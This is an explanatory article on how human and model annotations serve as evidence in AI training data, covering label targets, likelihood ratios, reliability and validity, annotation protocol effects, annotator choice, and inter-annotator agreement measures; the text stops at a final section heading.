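# Human labels as evidence about truth in AI training data

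## What it means for a label to be evidence

Most AI systems learn at some stage from labels. A label is a judgement about one item, recorded to train or test a model. It may be a category (this scan shows a tumour), a score, or a choice between two outputs. The annotator who gives the label may be a crowdworker, a trained rater, a specialist or another AI model. Developers treat the labels as the right answers and call them ground truth, even where the labels are wrong. Researchers dispute whether annotators discover ground truth or create it. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of annotation research, argues that they create it.

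A patient asked on HealthTap, a website where doctors answer questions from the public, whether lung reduction surgery would fix subcutaneous emphysema, a condition in which air collects under the skin. A doctor on the site said no. The air usually comes from a collapsed lung, and the treatment is a drainage tube between the ribs. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, put the same question to GPT-3, an older language model, which replied in one sentence that the surgery might improve the condition but was not guaranteed to.

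Suppose an annotator has to label that sentence. If the doctor is right, "correct" would be a mistake. "Preferred" might still be accurate, since many readers would rather have a gentle maybe than a flat no. If the developer has a written rule that answers must never promise a cure, "complies with the rule" is also accurate, because the sentence contains no promise. One label can be wrong while the others are accurate because they have different targets. A label's target is the fact or quality it is meant to record.

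### Three kinds of target

Whether the surgery helps is a factual target, because it is a fact about lungs that stays the same even if every annotator gets it wrong. To judge it, an annotator needs the relevant knowledge or access to someone who has it.

A judgement target consists of people's own judgements or preferences, such as which of two replies the users of a health app prefer. The correct answer depends only on what those users prefer. Annotators can still get it wrong. Students may like different replies from the app's mostly elderly users, and an annotator who has to predict what most people find offensive may predict badly. Expertise doesn't guarantee a correct label either, since a physician may prefer different answers from the ones patients prefer.

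With a rule target, the correct label depends on a written rule, such as one requiring the answer to tell a user with chest pain to call an ambulance. The annotator compares the answer with the rule, and private opinions about medicine or style ought not to matter. Annotators can still disagree about whether an answer meets the rule. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgements in which physicians had marked a chatbot's answer as meeting or not meeting a written criterion. Typically two physicians marked each case, and they split on 22.5% of the cases. Part of the difficulty is that rules contain words like "appropriate", which takes judgement to apply, and "accurate", which takes some knowledge of medicine. Criteria that called for an evaluation went with more disagreement in this dataset, although the study's measures of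 wording and length together explained only about 1% of it.

A label alone often doesn't show what it is evidence of. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) compares two well-known 2022 efforts to train chatbots on human judgements of helpfulness. The OpenAI researchers behind InstructGPT wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they screened prospective annotators for agreement with their own labels. Anthropic's researchers mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. So a "more helpful" label is evidence of what a few researchers would think in the first dataset, and of what a crowd of paid workers thought in the second. The question annotators are asked can make this clearer. In Coyne's examples, they may be asked whether an output is true given what they know, whether most people would find it offensive, or which output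 best fits company policy.

Coyne also describes an arrangement in which labels need not be evidence. If a developer assembles a representative panel and commits to following its votes on what a chatbot should refuse, the panel decides the matter, much as a legislature does, so it makes little sense to ask how accurate the votes are. One can still ask whether the developer chose the panel fairly. But anyone who claims that the panel's labels show the chatbot to be truthful or popular is using them as evidence, and the labels must then be good enough to support that claim.

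### How labels become a training signal

In supervised learning, the simplest method, a model receives an item and produces a probability for each possible label. The training program compares those probabilities with the recorded label and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make that label more probable. It repeats this many times across the whole set of items, but never checks the recorded labels against the target. If annotators habitually mark harmless shadows as tumours, a model that learns perfectly from their labels will do the same.

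Developers commonly train chatbots further with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), partly because people recognise a good reply more easily than they can define one. Annotators compare or rank replies to the same prompt. Where several annotators judged the same replies, the developer merges their choices. The developer then trains a second model, the reward model, on these choices to score any reply, and trains the chatbot to produce replies that score well. The reward model can score replies that no annotator has seen, so each human choice, including a mistaken one, affects the scores of many replies besides those the annotator compared. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) spells out a common assumption behind this process: for any two replies, there is a fixed probability that people prefer one to the other, and every recorded choice is a noisy sample of it.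 On this assumption, the noise should average out given enough samples.

### How much a label proves

A label is evidence for a claim if annotators are more likely to give it when the claim is true than when it is false. The likelihood ratio measures how much more likely:

likelihood ratio = P(label, if the claim is true) ÷ P(label, if the claim is false)

A ratio of 1 means the label has no bearing on the claim, and a ratio below 1 means the label is evidence against it.

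Suppose an annotator reads chatbot answers and flags the ones she thinks contain a medical error. She flags 90% of the answers that do contain an error and 20% of those that don't, so a flag has a likelihood ratio of 4.5. If 10% of the answers contain an error, then out of 1,000 answers she flags 90 of the 100 that have an error and 180 of the 900 that don't. Of the 270 flagged answers, 90 contain an error, so a flagged answer has a one in three chance of containing one.

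The figure is this low because sound answers outnumber bad ones nine to one, so even a modest false alarm rate produces more false alarms than correct flags. The calculation is quicker in odds, where starting odds of 1 to 9 multiplied by 4.5 give 1 to 2. The probability that a flag is correct therefore depends on the base rate, which is the share of items for which the claim is true.

| Share of answers with an error | Probability of an error if she flags the answer | Probability of an error if she does not |
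|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 33% | 1% |
| 50% | 82% | 11% |
| 90% | 98% | 53% |

The annotator is equally good in every row. This matters in practice because developers can change the base rate without noticing. They may try out an annotator on a test set with equal numbers of good and bad answers, find that four flags in five are right, and then set her to work on ordinary traffic where one answer in a hundred is bad. There, 22 of every 23 flags will be false alarms. (Her two rates may shift as well, if the errors in ordinary traffic are harder to spot than the ones in the test.)

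The likelihood ratio measures how strong a label is as evidence, and overall accuracy can't replace it. At a base rate of 10%, this annotator labels 810 of 1,000 answers correctly. Someone who never flags anything labels 900 correctly, but those labels are evidence of nothing because they would be the same whatever the answers contained.

Real labels can be nearly worthless in this way. Shekar and colleagues had four physicians rate 150 of GPT-3's medical answers for accuracy, and sorted the answers into high and low accuracy. They then showed lay participants a mixture of high-accuracy answers, low-accuracy answers and answers by doctors, without naming the source, and asked whether each answer was valid. The participants called 95% of the high-accuracy answers and 87% of the low-accuracy answers valid, which gives "valid" a likelihood ratio of about 1.09. The physicians had placed 56% of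 the 150 answers in the high group, so at these rates a layperson's "valid" raises the probability of high accuracy from 56% to 58%. Participants didn't answer "not valid" very often, but that label is more informative. They gave it about 2.6 times as often to low-accuracy answers as to high-accuracy ones, so it lowers the probability of high accuracy from 56% to about 33%.

The exact ratio probably won't carry over to newer chatbots. The low group also included answers that the physicians had mostly marked "maybe", so some of the lay judgments were less mistaken than they seem. Shekar and colleagues argue reasonably, but without measuring it, that the pattern will persist because newer models still produce false statements.

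The same lay labels are excellent evidence about whether ordinary readers find GPT-3's medical answers convincing. For that question, the labels come close to being the fact itself. Problems arise when someone collects labels for one target and cites them as evidence about another. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a table of common errors in preference data that includes the fluent wrong answer annotators prefer. Such a label may accurately record what the annotators liked, but it becomes an error when a developer reads it as a sign that the answer was right.

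### Reliability and validity

*Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) uses two long-standing concepts from survey research and psychology, reliability and validity, to describe how labelling can go wrong. Reliability is the degree to which repeating the labelling gives the same labels. Validity is the degree to which the labels measure the target and not something else.

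An annotator can give the same label repeatedly and still be wrong. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, imagine an annotator who twice marks as false the true claim that vitamin D deficiency can increase the risk of bone fractures. The same problem arises when the target is a judgement. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, describe an annotator who always reads "helpful" as "informative". His labels are consistent, but they measure the wrong thing if the developer wanted to know which replies people find supportive.

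Labels can also be right on average but vary when the same person repeats the task. Chew and colleagues borrow an example from surveys, in which someone who watches three hours of television a day answers two hours when first asked and four the next time. The average is correct even though both answers are wrong. An annotator's essay scores can vary in the same way, and if a developer keeps only one score per essay, that score includes the variation.

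Their model shows why repetition catches the one fault and misses the other. In its simplest form it treats a recorded label *Y* as a sum:

*Y* = μ + β + ρ + σ

Here μ is the truth about the item. β is error caused by the item itself, for instance because a sentence is ambiguous. ρ is the annotator's consistent tendency to err, such as the mistakes that come from having no medical training, and σ is momentary error, such as a slip caused by tiredness. (Where labels are categories and not numbers, the sum determines the probability of the right label.) When the same annotator labels the same item again, only σ changes, so repeated labels reveal σ, and averaging them can reduce it but not β or ρ. Adding annotators with other tendencies helps to reveal ρ, but a badly ambiguous item may mislead them too. Harvey and colleagues therefore warn against taking agreement between annotators as a sign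 of validity, since people can agree because they have all misread the instructions in the same way.

Unreliable labels are weaker evidence, and the likelihood ratio measures how much weaker. Suppose the annotator from the worked case gets bored and labels half of the answers by coin toss. She would then flag 70% of the answers with an error and 35% of those without. Her likelihood ratio would fall from 4.5 to 2, and at a base rate of 10%, the chance that a flagged answer contains an error would fall from 33% to 18%. Consistent labels can also be uninformative, since an annotator who never flags anything is perfectly consistent but gives no evidence about which answers contain errors.

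Researchers seldom check whether their annotators would give the same label twice. Harvey and colleagues cite a count by Abercrombie and colleagues, who found that 56 of more than 80,000 papers in the ACL Anthology, a large archive of research on language technology, reported a measure of this consistency. Where the data allow a check, annotators can turn out to be inconsistent. In PRISM, a public collection of people's ratings of chatbot replies, Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 pairs of near-identical exchanges that the same person had rated. In about a fifth of the pairs, the two ratings differed by 15 points or more on a 100-point scale. In the most striking case, a user wrote "Hello", the chatbot offered its help, and one annotator rated this exchange 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

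The mean of those three ratings is about 53, but it would be odd to call that the annotator's real opinion of the greeting. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that in such cases there was no preference to report. If they are right, the usual remedy of collecting more labels and averaging them fails here because there is no preference to estimate. Factual questions are less vulnerable to this problem, because the state of a patient's lungs is no less definite when an annotator wavers.

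To learn an annotator's error rates on a factual target, one needs the truth about some items from another source, which is often more annotators. The accuracy standard in the study of GPT-3's answers was the opinion of four physicians. In a side experiment, three of them knew which answers came from the AI and which from doctors, and they gave the AI's answers significantly lower marks for accuracy. Six other physicians, who did not know, marked the two kinds of answer about equally. Different people did the marking, so knowledge of the source may not explain the whole gap. Still, two files of physicians' accuracy labels could have the same format and deserve quite different degrees of trust. Before using such labels to support a claim about accuracy, one must know how they were made, including at least who the physicians were and whether anyone had told them where the answers came from.

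## Deciding what is labelled, by whom and under what instructions

A file of labels usually contains the answers and very little about how annotators reached them. To list the decisions behind such files, Harvey and colleagues reviewed 132 publications on annotation quality and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation projects, nine of whom had also managed one. They found that many of the decisions were defaults that teams had neither questioned nor written down. All these decisions together form the annotation protocol, which is everything that determines how annotators produce labels: the question, the instructions, the permitted answers, the time and pay, the choice of annotators and any review of their work.

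### From a target to a question

If a company wants to find hate speech, its annotators need to know whether a post counts when it quotes a slur to complain about it, and whether an insult to one person counts or only an insult to a group. A team can settle such questions in a definition before labelling starts, as social scientists tend to do. One researcher told Harvey and colleagues that people who knew the relevant theories had rated every proposed label for clarity, concision, practicality and fit with the theory.

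The alternative is to let the annotators define the concept. This is cheap, and it is the right choice if the company wants to know what people understand by hate speech. If it wanted something more specific, the problem may go unnoticed until someone tries to combine two datasets. Harvey and colleagues cite a review of datasets that mark negation in text, which found that a third of them had no guidelines and the rest had guidelines too incomplete or inconsistent for anyone to compare the labels properly.

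A vague target also makes it easy to check labels against the wrong thing. In another study they cite, annotators marked fine-grained emotions at particular moments in videos of faces, but practitioners judged the labels by whether a model built on them could predict that a person was generally sad. A model might pass that test even if many of the labels were wrong.

The team then has to turn the target into something an annotator can check. Scientists who catalogued fresh impact craters on Mars counted a crater as fresh if they had one picture of the spot without it and a later picture with it. Two annotators should rarely disagree about whether a crater meets that rule. But Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026) point out in *Position* that the rule probably gave some fresh craters the wrong label, because nobody had photographed the spot beforehand. This error could be mistaken for a discovery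 about Mars, since fresh craters would seem most common wherever spacecraft had taken the most pictures.

Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, describe a general trade-off between consistency and validity. A mechanical rule, such as counting a keyword, gives the same result whoever applies it, but is usually less valid. A count of slurs would miss politely worded hatred and would include victims who repeat the abuse they received. A question that calls for judgement can handle both cases correctly, but annotators will answer it less consistently.

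### Units and permitted answers

Most of the researchers Harvey and colleagues interviewed had found it hard to choose the unit, the stretch of material that gets one label. One of them labelled trial transcripts for gender stereotypes. Lawyers and witnesses interrupt each other, so a single claim about a woman's sexual behaviour could run across several sentences, and annotators didn't know whether to mark it once or three times. The team moved to longer passages to improve agreement, but the labels then no longer showed how often a claim was repeated. This matters because listeners will probably remember a claim better if they hear it five times than if they hear it once.

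Short units suit questions about how often or exactly where something occurs, while longer ones suit material that makes sense only in context. If the unit is too short, annotators disagree about boundaries or guess from fragments. A unit that is too long is harder to notice, because annotators may agree closely even though the counts are no longer meaningful.

Preparing the material can remove evidence too. Another interviewee wanted crowdworkers to judge how clear websites' terms of service were. Removing the web code would also have removed the bold type and font sizes, which affect clarity, but leaving it in would have made the text hard to read. Such decisions can constrain work long afterwards. The makers of MNIST, a widely used collection of handwritten digits, shrank its images to 28 by 28 pixels in the 1990s because computers were weak. Högberg and colleagues note that people still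 have to shrink new images to that size to use a classifier trained on MNIST.

The list of permitted answers limits what annotators can report. In a well-known collection of 25,000 tweets, the original annotators could label a tweet as hate speech or offensive language but not both. Kern, Eckman and colleagues thought this too restrictive and let their own annotators choose both in *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023). The original share of tweets labelled "offensive" therefore leaves out those that annotators found both offensive and hateful but labelled as hate speech.

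A "cannot tell" option is useful because a forced guess is indistinguishable from a judgement in the recorded labels. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) split this option in two. Annotators judged whether uses of antithesis, a rhetorical contrast, in research papers were annoying or legitimate. They could also answer "unsure" if they couldn't decide or "garbled" if the software had mangled the text. The distinction is useful because more annotators may help with a hard case but not with an unreadable one. Harvey and colleagues recommend a "cannot tell" option because it helps to separate unclear instructions from items that lack the necessary information. But a tired annotator can use it to skip work, so a large difference between annotators in how often they choose it is a warning sign.

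Even if annotators can record doubt, someone may delete it later. A popular mushroom dataset draws on a field guide that gives the edibility of some mushrooms as unknown. The dataset's maker put these in the poisonous class, and the published data don't show which ones. Treating them as poisonous is sensible for anyone deciding what to eat, but a researcher who uses the dataset to measure how well a model recognises poisonous mushrooms may mark the model wrong for calling a harmless one edible.

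### Layout and wording

The arrangement of questions on the screen can change the answers, even when the questions stay the same. Kern and colleagues took 3,000 tweets from the collection of 25,000 and recruited 917 annotators through Prolific, which supplies paid research participants. Everyone read the same definitions and judged whether tweets contained hate speech and whether they contained offensive language. The researchers randomly assigned each annotator to one of five layouts, and each layout covered all 3,000 tweets.

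| Layout | Labels of "hate speech" | Labels of "offensive" |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 26.8% | 51.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 29.6% | 58.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 28.2% | 58.5% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 33.5% | 54.4% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 31.8% | 59.0% |

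The fourth layout produced a quarter more hate speech labels than the first. The single screen produced the lowest figures for both labels, and Kern and colleagues suspect that it is the most common layout in practice, since it needs the fewest clicks. In the last two layouts, annotators used each label less often when its question came in the second batch, perhaps because they were tired by then. An earlier experiment by Beck and colleagues found a larger order effect. Its annotators called 46.6% of tweets hate speech when that question came first and 39.3% when it came second.

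Kern and colleagues also trained a separate copy of BERT, an older language model, on the labels from each layout. They tested the copies on labels pooled from all five layouts, using balanced accuracy, which averages a model's accuracy on tweets with the label and its accuracy on tweets without it. The scores varied modestly, from 77.2% to 80.2% for offensive language and from 68.1% to 70.4% for hate speech. On another measure, performance depended more on which layout produced the test labels than on which produced the training labels, so the same model could score differently if its test labels were collected with another layout.

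This experiment cannot show which layout gave the most accurate labels, because there was no independent standard for hate speech to compare them with. Survey researchers have found that opinion questions are more sensitive to wording and order than factual ones, so the effects of layout might be smaller when annotators mark, say, whether a photograph contains a bicycle.

In 2023 Kern and colleagues didn't know whether language models used as annotators would be prone to such effects. There is now some evidence that they are, at least for wording. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) reports a test of several phrasings of one prompt that were supposed to mean the same thing. Swapping in synonyms moved the model's annotations by about 3 percentage points, which could be chance. Turning verbs into nouns moved them by 16.5 points, and a version with rearranged clauses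 differed from the other phrasings by 8 to 28 points. A model is likely to apply the same odd reading of an instruction to the whole dataset, whereas odd readings within a crowd may partly cancel out. It therefore makes sense to try several paraphrases on a sample first.

### Asking for a view or applying a rule

Dataset creators can ask annotators for their own opinions or tell them to apply a rule that someone else has written. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) calls the first approach descriptive and the second prescriptive. Descriptive instructions suit questions about what people think, such as which posts the public finds hateful, while prescriptive instructions suit questions about how a rule applies, such as which posts break a platform's policy.

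They tested the difference on 200 posts from the same collection of tweets, with 60 annotators randomly split into three groups of 20. The descriptive group answered "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The prescriptive group was given detailed guidelines and asked whether the post met the criteria for hate speech. The control group was asked the same question as the prescriptive group but was given only a short definition.

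| Group | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Control, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa is 0 if annotators agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 if they always agree. It is low for the descriptive group because annotators answering at random, in the same proportions as the group did, would already have agreed about 67% of the time.

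The control group is the most useful part of the experiment for anyone who writes instructions. Its annotators had the prescriptive question and a definition, but they agreed no better than people who were giving their personal opinions, and the two groups didn't differ systematically in which posts they disagreed about. So the detailed guidelines, rather than the question alone, made the difference. A company that asks annotators whether posts meet its criteria, but supplies only a sentence or two of criteria, will probably collect opinions and may mistake them for applications of its policy.

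The 93.7% shows that the guidelines led people to apply much the same rule, but not that the rule describes hate speech well. Writing the rule down lets outsiders read it and object to it.

Good guidelines are hard to write. In 2021 a whistleblower shared 300 pages of instructions for Facebook's moderators, and few people could keep that much in mind. Shorter guidelines have more gaps, which annotators fill with their own views. Some gaps are easy to close once someone notices them. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026), which studied labels for evaluative language, found that guidelines must specify whether to mark implicit evaluation. "The train was only forty minutes late" contains no word of blame, so without an instruction, careful annotators will disagree about whether to mark it. When Nakamura and colleagues clarified underspecified instructions, agreement rose both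 among people and between people and language models.

Descriptive labelling needs shorter instructions than prescriptive labelling but more annotators. With three annotators, the share who find a post hateful can only be none, one third, two thirds or all, which gives a very rough picture of public opinion. Röttger and colleagues mention a study that used 641 annotators but could cover only 15 posts. They argue that teams should choose one approach openly, because the choice determines what disagreement means. Disagreement under descriptive instructions is partly the information the team wanted, while under prescriptive instructions it points to a mistake or a gap in the guidelines. Someone who inherits the labels without knowing which instructions applied can't tell a difference of opinion from an error.

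Neither approach quite fits a factual target, such as whether a scan shows a tumour. An annotator's personal feeling about the scan doesn't matter in itself, and a rule for reading it is useful only as far as it picks out real tumours. If the guidelines say to mark every shadow above a certain size, annotators may agree almost perfectly, but their labels will record how large the shadows are rather than whether they are tumours.

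### Experts, crowdworkers, people with direct experience and models

All ten researchers who spoke to Harvey and colleagues raised the choice of annotators. They saw human experts as the gold standard, but most couldn't afford to use them regularly. Whether experts are worth the money depends on what is being labelled and how well cheaper annotators do. Lay readers, for instance, were poor judges of GPT-3's medical answers.

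Crowdworkers can come close to an expert on tasks that need less specialist knowledge. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) had six screened German speakers label TikTok comments for hate speech, and had an expert relabel 120 of them without seeing the crowd's labels. The expert agreed with the crowd's majority on 88.3% of these comments, and on 96.3% of those where the crowd was unanimous. The expert also agreed more with individual crowdworkers (a kappa of 0.65) than they did with one another (0.47), although the second figure covers all 1,200 comments. This is roughly what one would expect if crowdworkers make scattered mistakes and the expert makes fewer. A team with similar results could reasonably accept unanimous labels and have the expert label only the other items.

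*LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) screened 230 crowdworkers with a qualification task that involved marking errors in texts, and 50 went forward. The researchers scored them against gold labels, which are labels made with extra care and used to check others. This screening is sensible if the gold labels are right. If they are wrong, the team selects people who share its mistakes, and the high agreement that follows is little evidence that their labels are correct.

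Experts also disagree. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) compared how three experts rated the same conversations. One was a professor who had led hundreds of workshops on the subject. The experts differed often enough, and reasonably enough, that the paper argues against treating expert ratings as ground truth. Hiring experts as labellers doesn't produce a single right answer if the question doesn't have one.

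Direct experience qualifies annotators in a different way from training. In one project that Röttger and colleagues describe, harassment directed at women journalists was labelled by women journalists, who know which phrases tend to precede a threat. Outsiders may miss those phrases. Other work they cite found that annotators who weren't Black were more likely to rate African American English as toxic. A team of similar annotators could have agreed with one another without noticing that the dialect had affected their labels. But direct experience doesn't make people the best source for every question. *The Consensus Trap* reports that annotators flag hate speech more often when it targets their own racial group. Their labels may therefore be better evidence of how the speech affects that group, but they may also be less accurate as predictions of what the general public would flag.

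Experience can also improve labels on a factual target, and researchers can measure the improvement when they already know the answers. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025) found that frequent users accurately tell AI-generated text from human writing. The researchers knew where each article came from, so they could check the labels against its origin and not only against other annotators' labels.

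Language models are now a serious alternative to human labellers for some of this work. Nakamura and colleagues took 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies and gave identical labelling instructions to 13 models, three doctoral students and 165 crowdworkers. Apart from those of one older and weaker model, the models' labels agreed with the students' about as well as the students' agreed with each other. The crowdworkers' labels agreed with the students' substantially less. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* reports that a model labelled evaluative language more accurately than linguists in training and almost as accurately as a senior researcher.

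The first result calls for caution because the three students were the paper's authors, and GPT-5.5 helped to draft the instructions that it and the other models followed. The authors got similar results when they repeated the analysis with the original, more detailed instructions from three studies. But the analysis measured agreement, not truth, so the models and the students may share mistakes. Harvey and colleagues' interviewees thought that models made fewer errors than people but that the errors were harder to explain. A team considering replacing human labellers with models needs evidence from its own task, and *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) proposes a statistical procedure for getting it. If the labels are meant to record what people prefer, a model's label is at best a prediction.

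Many teams now have a model suggest labels and ask people to check them. This is faster, but people tend to accept a plausible suggestion even where they would have chosen differently on their own, so their agreement with the model can look like independent confirmation when it isn't. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) compares annotators who see suggestions in various formats with a control group that labels the same passages without any, which can expose the problem. A production team can make a similar comparison on a small scale by hiding the suggestions for a random sample of items.

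### Crowdworkers who pass the task to a chatbot

A developer may pay for human labels and unknowingly get a chatbot's. Estimates of how often online participants use chatbots vary widely. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, found that 1% of submissions on Prolific were made with ChatGPT's help. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, suspected chatbot use by 8% of their participants on Prolific and 83.7% of those on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks.

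Sehgal and colleagues had more direct evidence. They matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 workers who used it at least weekly with 712,930 submissions made between December 2022 and February 2026. About 68% of these workers had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, but most did so rarely. Twenty-one people accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions, and the published figures imply that even they used it in only about one submission in twenty. The count excludes other chatbots, which most of the workers also used, and covers all kinds of research tasks, so the rate for labelling alone could be higher or lower.

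Xu and Malkin ran a five-minute survey in the summer of 2025 with about 50 people on each platform. They counted participants who admitted using AI or who copied and pasted suspiciously. The 8% on Prolific is only four people, but the gap between the platforms is too large to be chance. About two fifths of the Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses, so some of them may not have been separate individuals. The type of task probably matters too. An earlier study they cite estimated that 33% to 46% of Mechanical Turk workers used AI to summarise texts, which a chatbot can do in seconds.

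Workers can use AI even for labelling that consists of clicks, where it is harder to detect than in written answers. In Sehgal and colleagues' data, 53% of the AI-assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or exact answers. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) surveyed 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowdworkers. Of the 44 who had noticed AI-generated answers, most cited the writing style, which a click on "hateful" doesn't have. Prolific's detector covers only open-ended questions. Workers also run little risk of being refused payment, since researchers approved all 60 assisted submissions for which Sehgal and colleagues could confirm both a ban on AI and a decision about payment.

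The most likely sign of chatbot use in a dataset is too much agreement. Three annotators who consult the same chatbot may give the same answer, but their agreement is little more evidence than a single label. When Xu and Malkin asked participants whom they would like to have dinner with, 16 of the 46 suspected AI users named a scientist, compared with only one of the other participants. The suspected users also did worse on a multiple-choice comprehension question that current chatbots answer easily. They probably answered it carelessly without a chatbot, so old-fashioned checks like this one are still useful.

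Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk didn't solve the problem, since 29% of those participants gave answers that were irrelevant or too short to use. Chatbot use on Prolific was concentrated among certain workers, so checking workers' records across many projects may help. The effect of hidden chatbot use again depends on what the label is meant to record. A chatbot may improve a factual label, although the developer will then be mistaken about where the errors come from. If a chatbot supplies a preference label, the label no longer reports the worker's own preference.

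### Whether ground truth is constructed

Because of choices like these, *The Consensus Trap*, a review of 346 papers, treats ground truth as something people construct. Högberg and colleagues apply this claim to every ground truth, including those based on instruments and expert readings. Aroyo and Welty's much-cited 2015 article "Truth Is a Lie" made a related argument earlier, that disagreement among careful annotators can reveal ambiguity and is not always error.

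The evidence supports the claim that "ground truth" depends on how labels are collected, if the term means the labels that developers treat as correct. Kern and colleagues got different labels for the same tweets by rearranging the labelling screen, and Röttger and colleagues did so by changing the instructions. But people also use the term for the facts that the labels are supposed to report, and these results don't show that those facts depend on how labels are collected. The air has a temperature even though a thermometer's reading depends on where someone hangs it.

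In their own example of the Martian craters, Högberg and colleagues write that the catalogue's rule probably labelled some genuinely fresh craters as not fresh. That can be true only if a crater's age is independent of its label. In response to the suggestion that experts are neutral instruments, they point out that medical experts contradict each other and sometimes themselves. This is a good reason to distrust a single expert's labels, but it doesn't show that the patient's condition is undecided.

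They also discuss a model that sorted the surface of Mars into 14 types of terrain with 74% accuracy. Its developers then assigned the same pixels to five broader classes and trained a new model, which reached 92%. Högberg and colleagues say that nobody can call either ground truth the right one without knowing its purpose. But the two sets of labels needn't conflict, because a patch of ground can belong to both a narrow class and the broader class that contains it, just as an animal can be both a spaniel and a dog.

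The higher score could come from merging classes, so it isn't evidence that the terrain depends on the labels either. Suppose the first model often confused two kinds of sand. Under 14 classes each confusion is an error, but once both kinds count as "sand" it is correct. If each narrow class falls inside one broad class, regrouping the first model's answers could have raised its 74% score but not lowered it, and would have added no information about Mars. Both percentages measure agreement with the labels, so neither shows how often the labels match the ground.

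Which distinctions matter depends on the purpose. If one of the five classes includes both firm ground and sand that would trap a rover, the model with 92% accuracy is the worse guide to a landing site. That is a reason to choose classes carefully, but only if some of the ground really would trap a rover.

The claim of construction is much stronger for judgement and rule targets. Hate speech has no boundary that everyone would recognise before someone defines it, so two teams with different definitions may be measuring different things without either being mistaken. *The Consensus Trap* gives the example of safety in public spaces, where men's perceptions miss risks that women experience. Whether a street feels safe depends on who is walking down it, so the choice of annotators partly determines what the labels are about. By contrast, the number of assaults on that street last year doesn't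 depend on the annotators, even if the police recorded it badly.

Högberg and colleagues suggest building more than one ground truth for the same problem and comparing the results, which is sound practical advice whichever side is right. A team could relabel a few hundred items with another reasonable definition, layout or group of annotators, and see whether its conclusion changes. If it does, the team has to report which protocol the conclusion depends on. If it doesn't, the protocol is less likely to have produced the conclusion, though all the versions may still share an error.

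## Measuring agreement between annotators

Agreement between annotators is the usual measure of label quality because a team can always calculate it without knowing the right answers. The team gives the same items to two people and counts how often their labels match. Measuring accuracy requires the right answers, and a team that had those for every item wouldn't need annotators. Seven of the ten researchers whom Harvey and colleagues interviewed had calculated agreement. Several doubted that high agreement meant correct labels, but they felt they needed a high figure before outsiders would accept their data.

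### Raw agreement, kappa and alpha

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two annotators give the same label. Suppose Ana and Ben each look for harmful replies among the same 1,000 chatbot replies. Each marks 50 as harmful, including 25 that they both mark.

| | Ben: harmful | Ben: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana: harmful | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| Ana: harmless | 25 | 925 | 950 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

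The two annotators' labels match on the 25 replies that both marked and the 925 that neither marked, so raw agreement is 950 out of 1,000, or 95%. If each had picked 50 replies at random, their labels would still have matched on about 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.5% of the replies.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) ÷ (1 − *P*ₑ)

Here *P*ₒ is raw agreement and *P*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each annotator uses each label. Ana and Ben would agree 90.5% of the time by chance, so they could exceed chance by at most 9.5 percentage points. They exceeded it by 4.5, so kappa is 0.045 ÷ 0.095, or about 0.47.

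Krippendorff's alpha works from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − *D*ₒ ÷ *D*ₑ

*D*ₒ is the observed disagreement and *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. For Ana and Ben, alpha is also about 0.47. The two measures can differ because kappa estimates chance from how often each annotator uses each label, while alpha pools everyone's labels. If Ben marked far more replies than Ana, kappa would be a little higher than alpha. The difference is usually small, but *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein and Poesio, 2008) cites work showing that the way chance is estimated can determine whether the same labels meet an accepted threshold.

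Alpha is more flexible because it lets a team decide how serious each disagreement is. On a five-point scale, a team might square the distances, so that a 1 against a 5 counts sixteen times as much as a 4 against a 5. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, sets out which measure suits which data:

| Labels | Suitable measure |
|---|---|
| Two annotators, unordered categories, no missing labels | Cohen's kappa |
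| Three or more annotators, unordered categories, equal numbers of labels per item | Fleiss' kappa |
| Two or more annotators, with ordered categories, numerical scores or missing labels | Krippendorff's alpha |

*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) is a typical case for using alpha, since its annotators rated the similarity of pairs of responses on a five-point scale and didn't all rate the same pairs. Alpha was 0.61 for similarity of form but only 0.33 for similarity of meaning. A single figure for the whole project would not have shown this difference.

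Some teams report a correlation between annotators' scores instead, which can mislead. If one annotator gives every essay two points fewer than another does, their scores correlate perfectly even though they never agree.

### Rare categories and fixed thresholds

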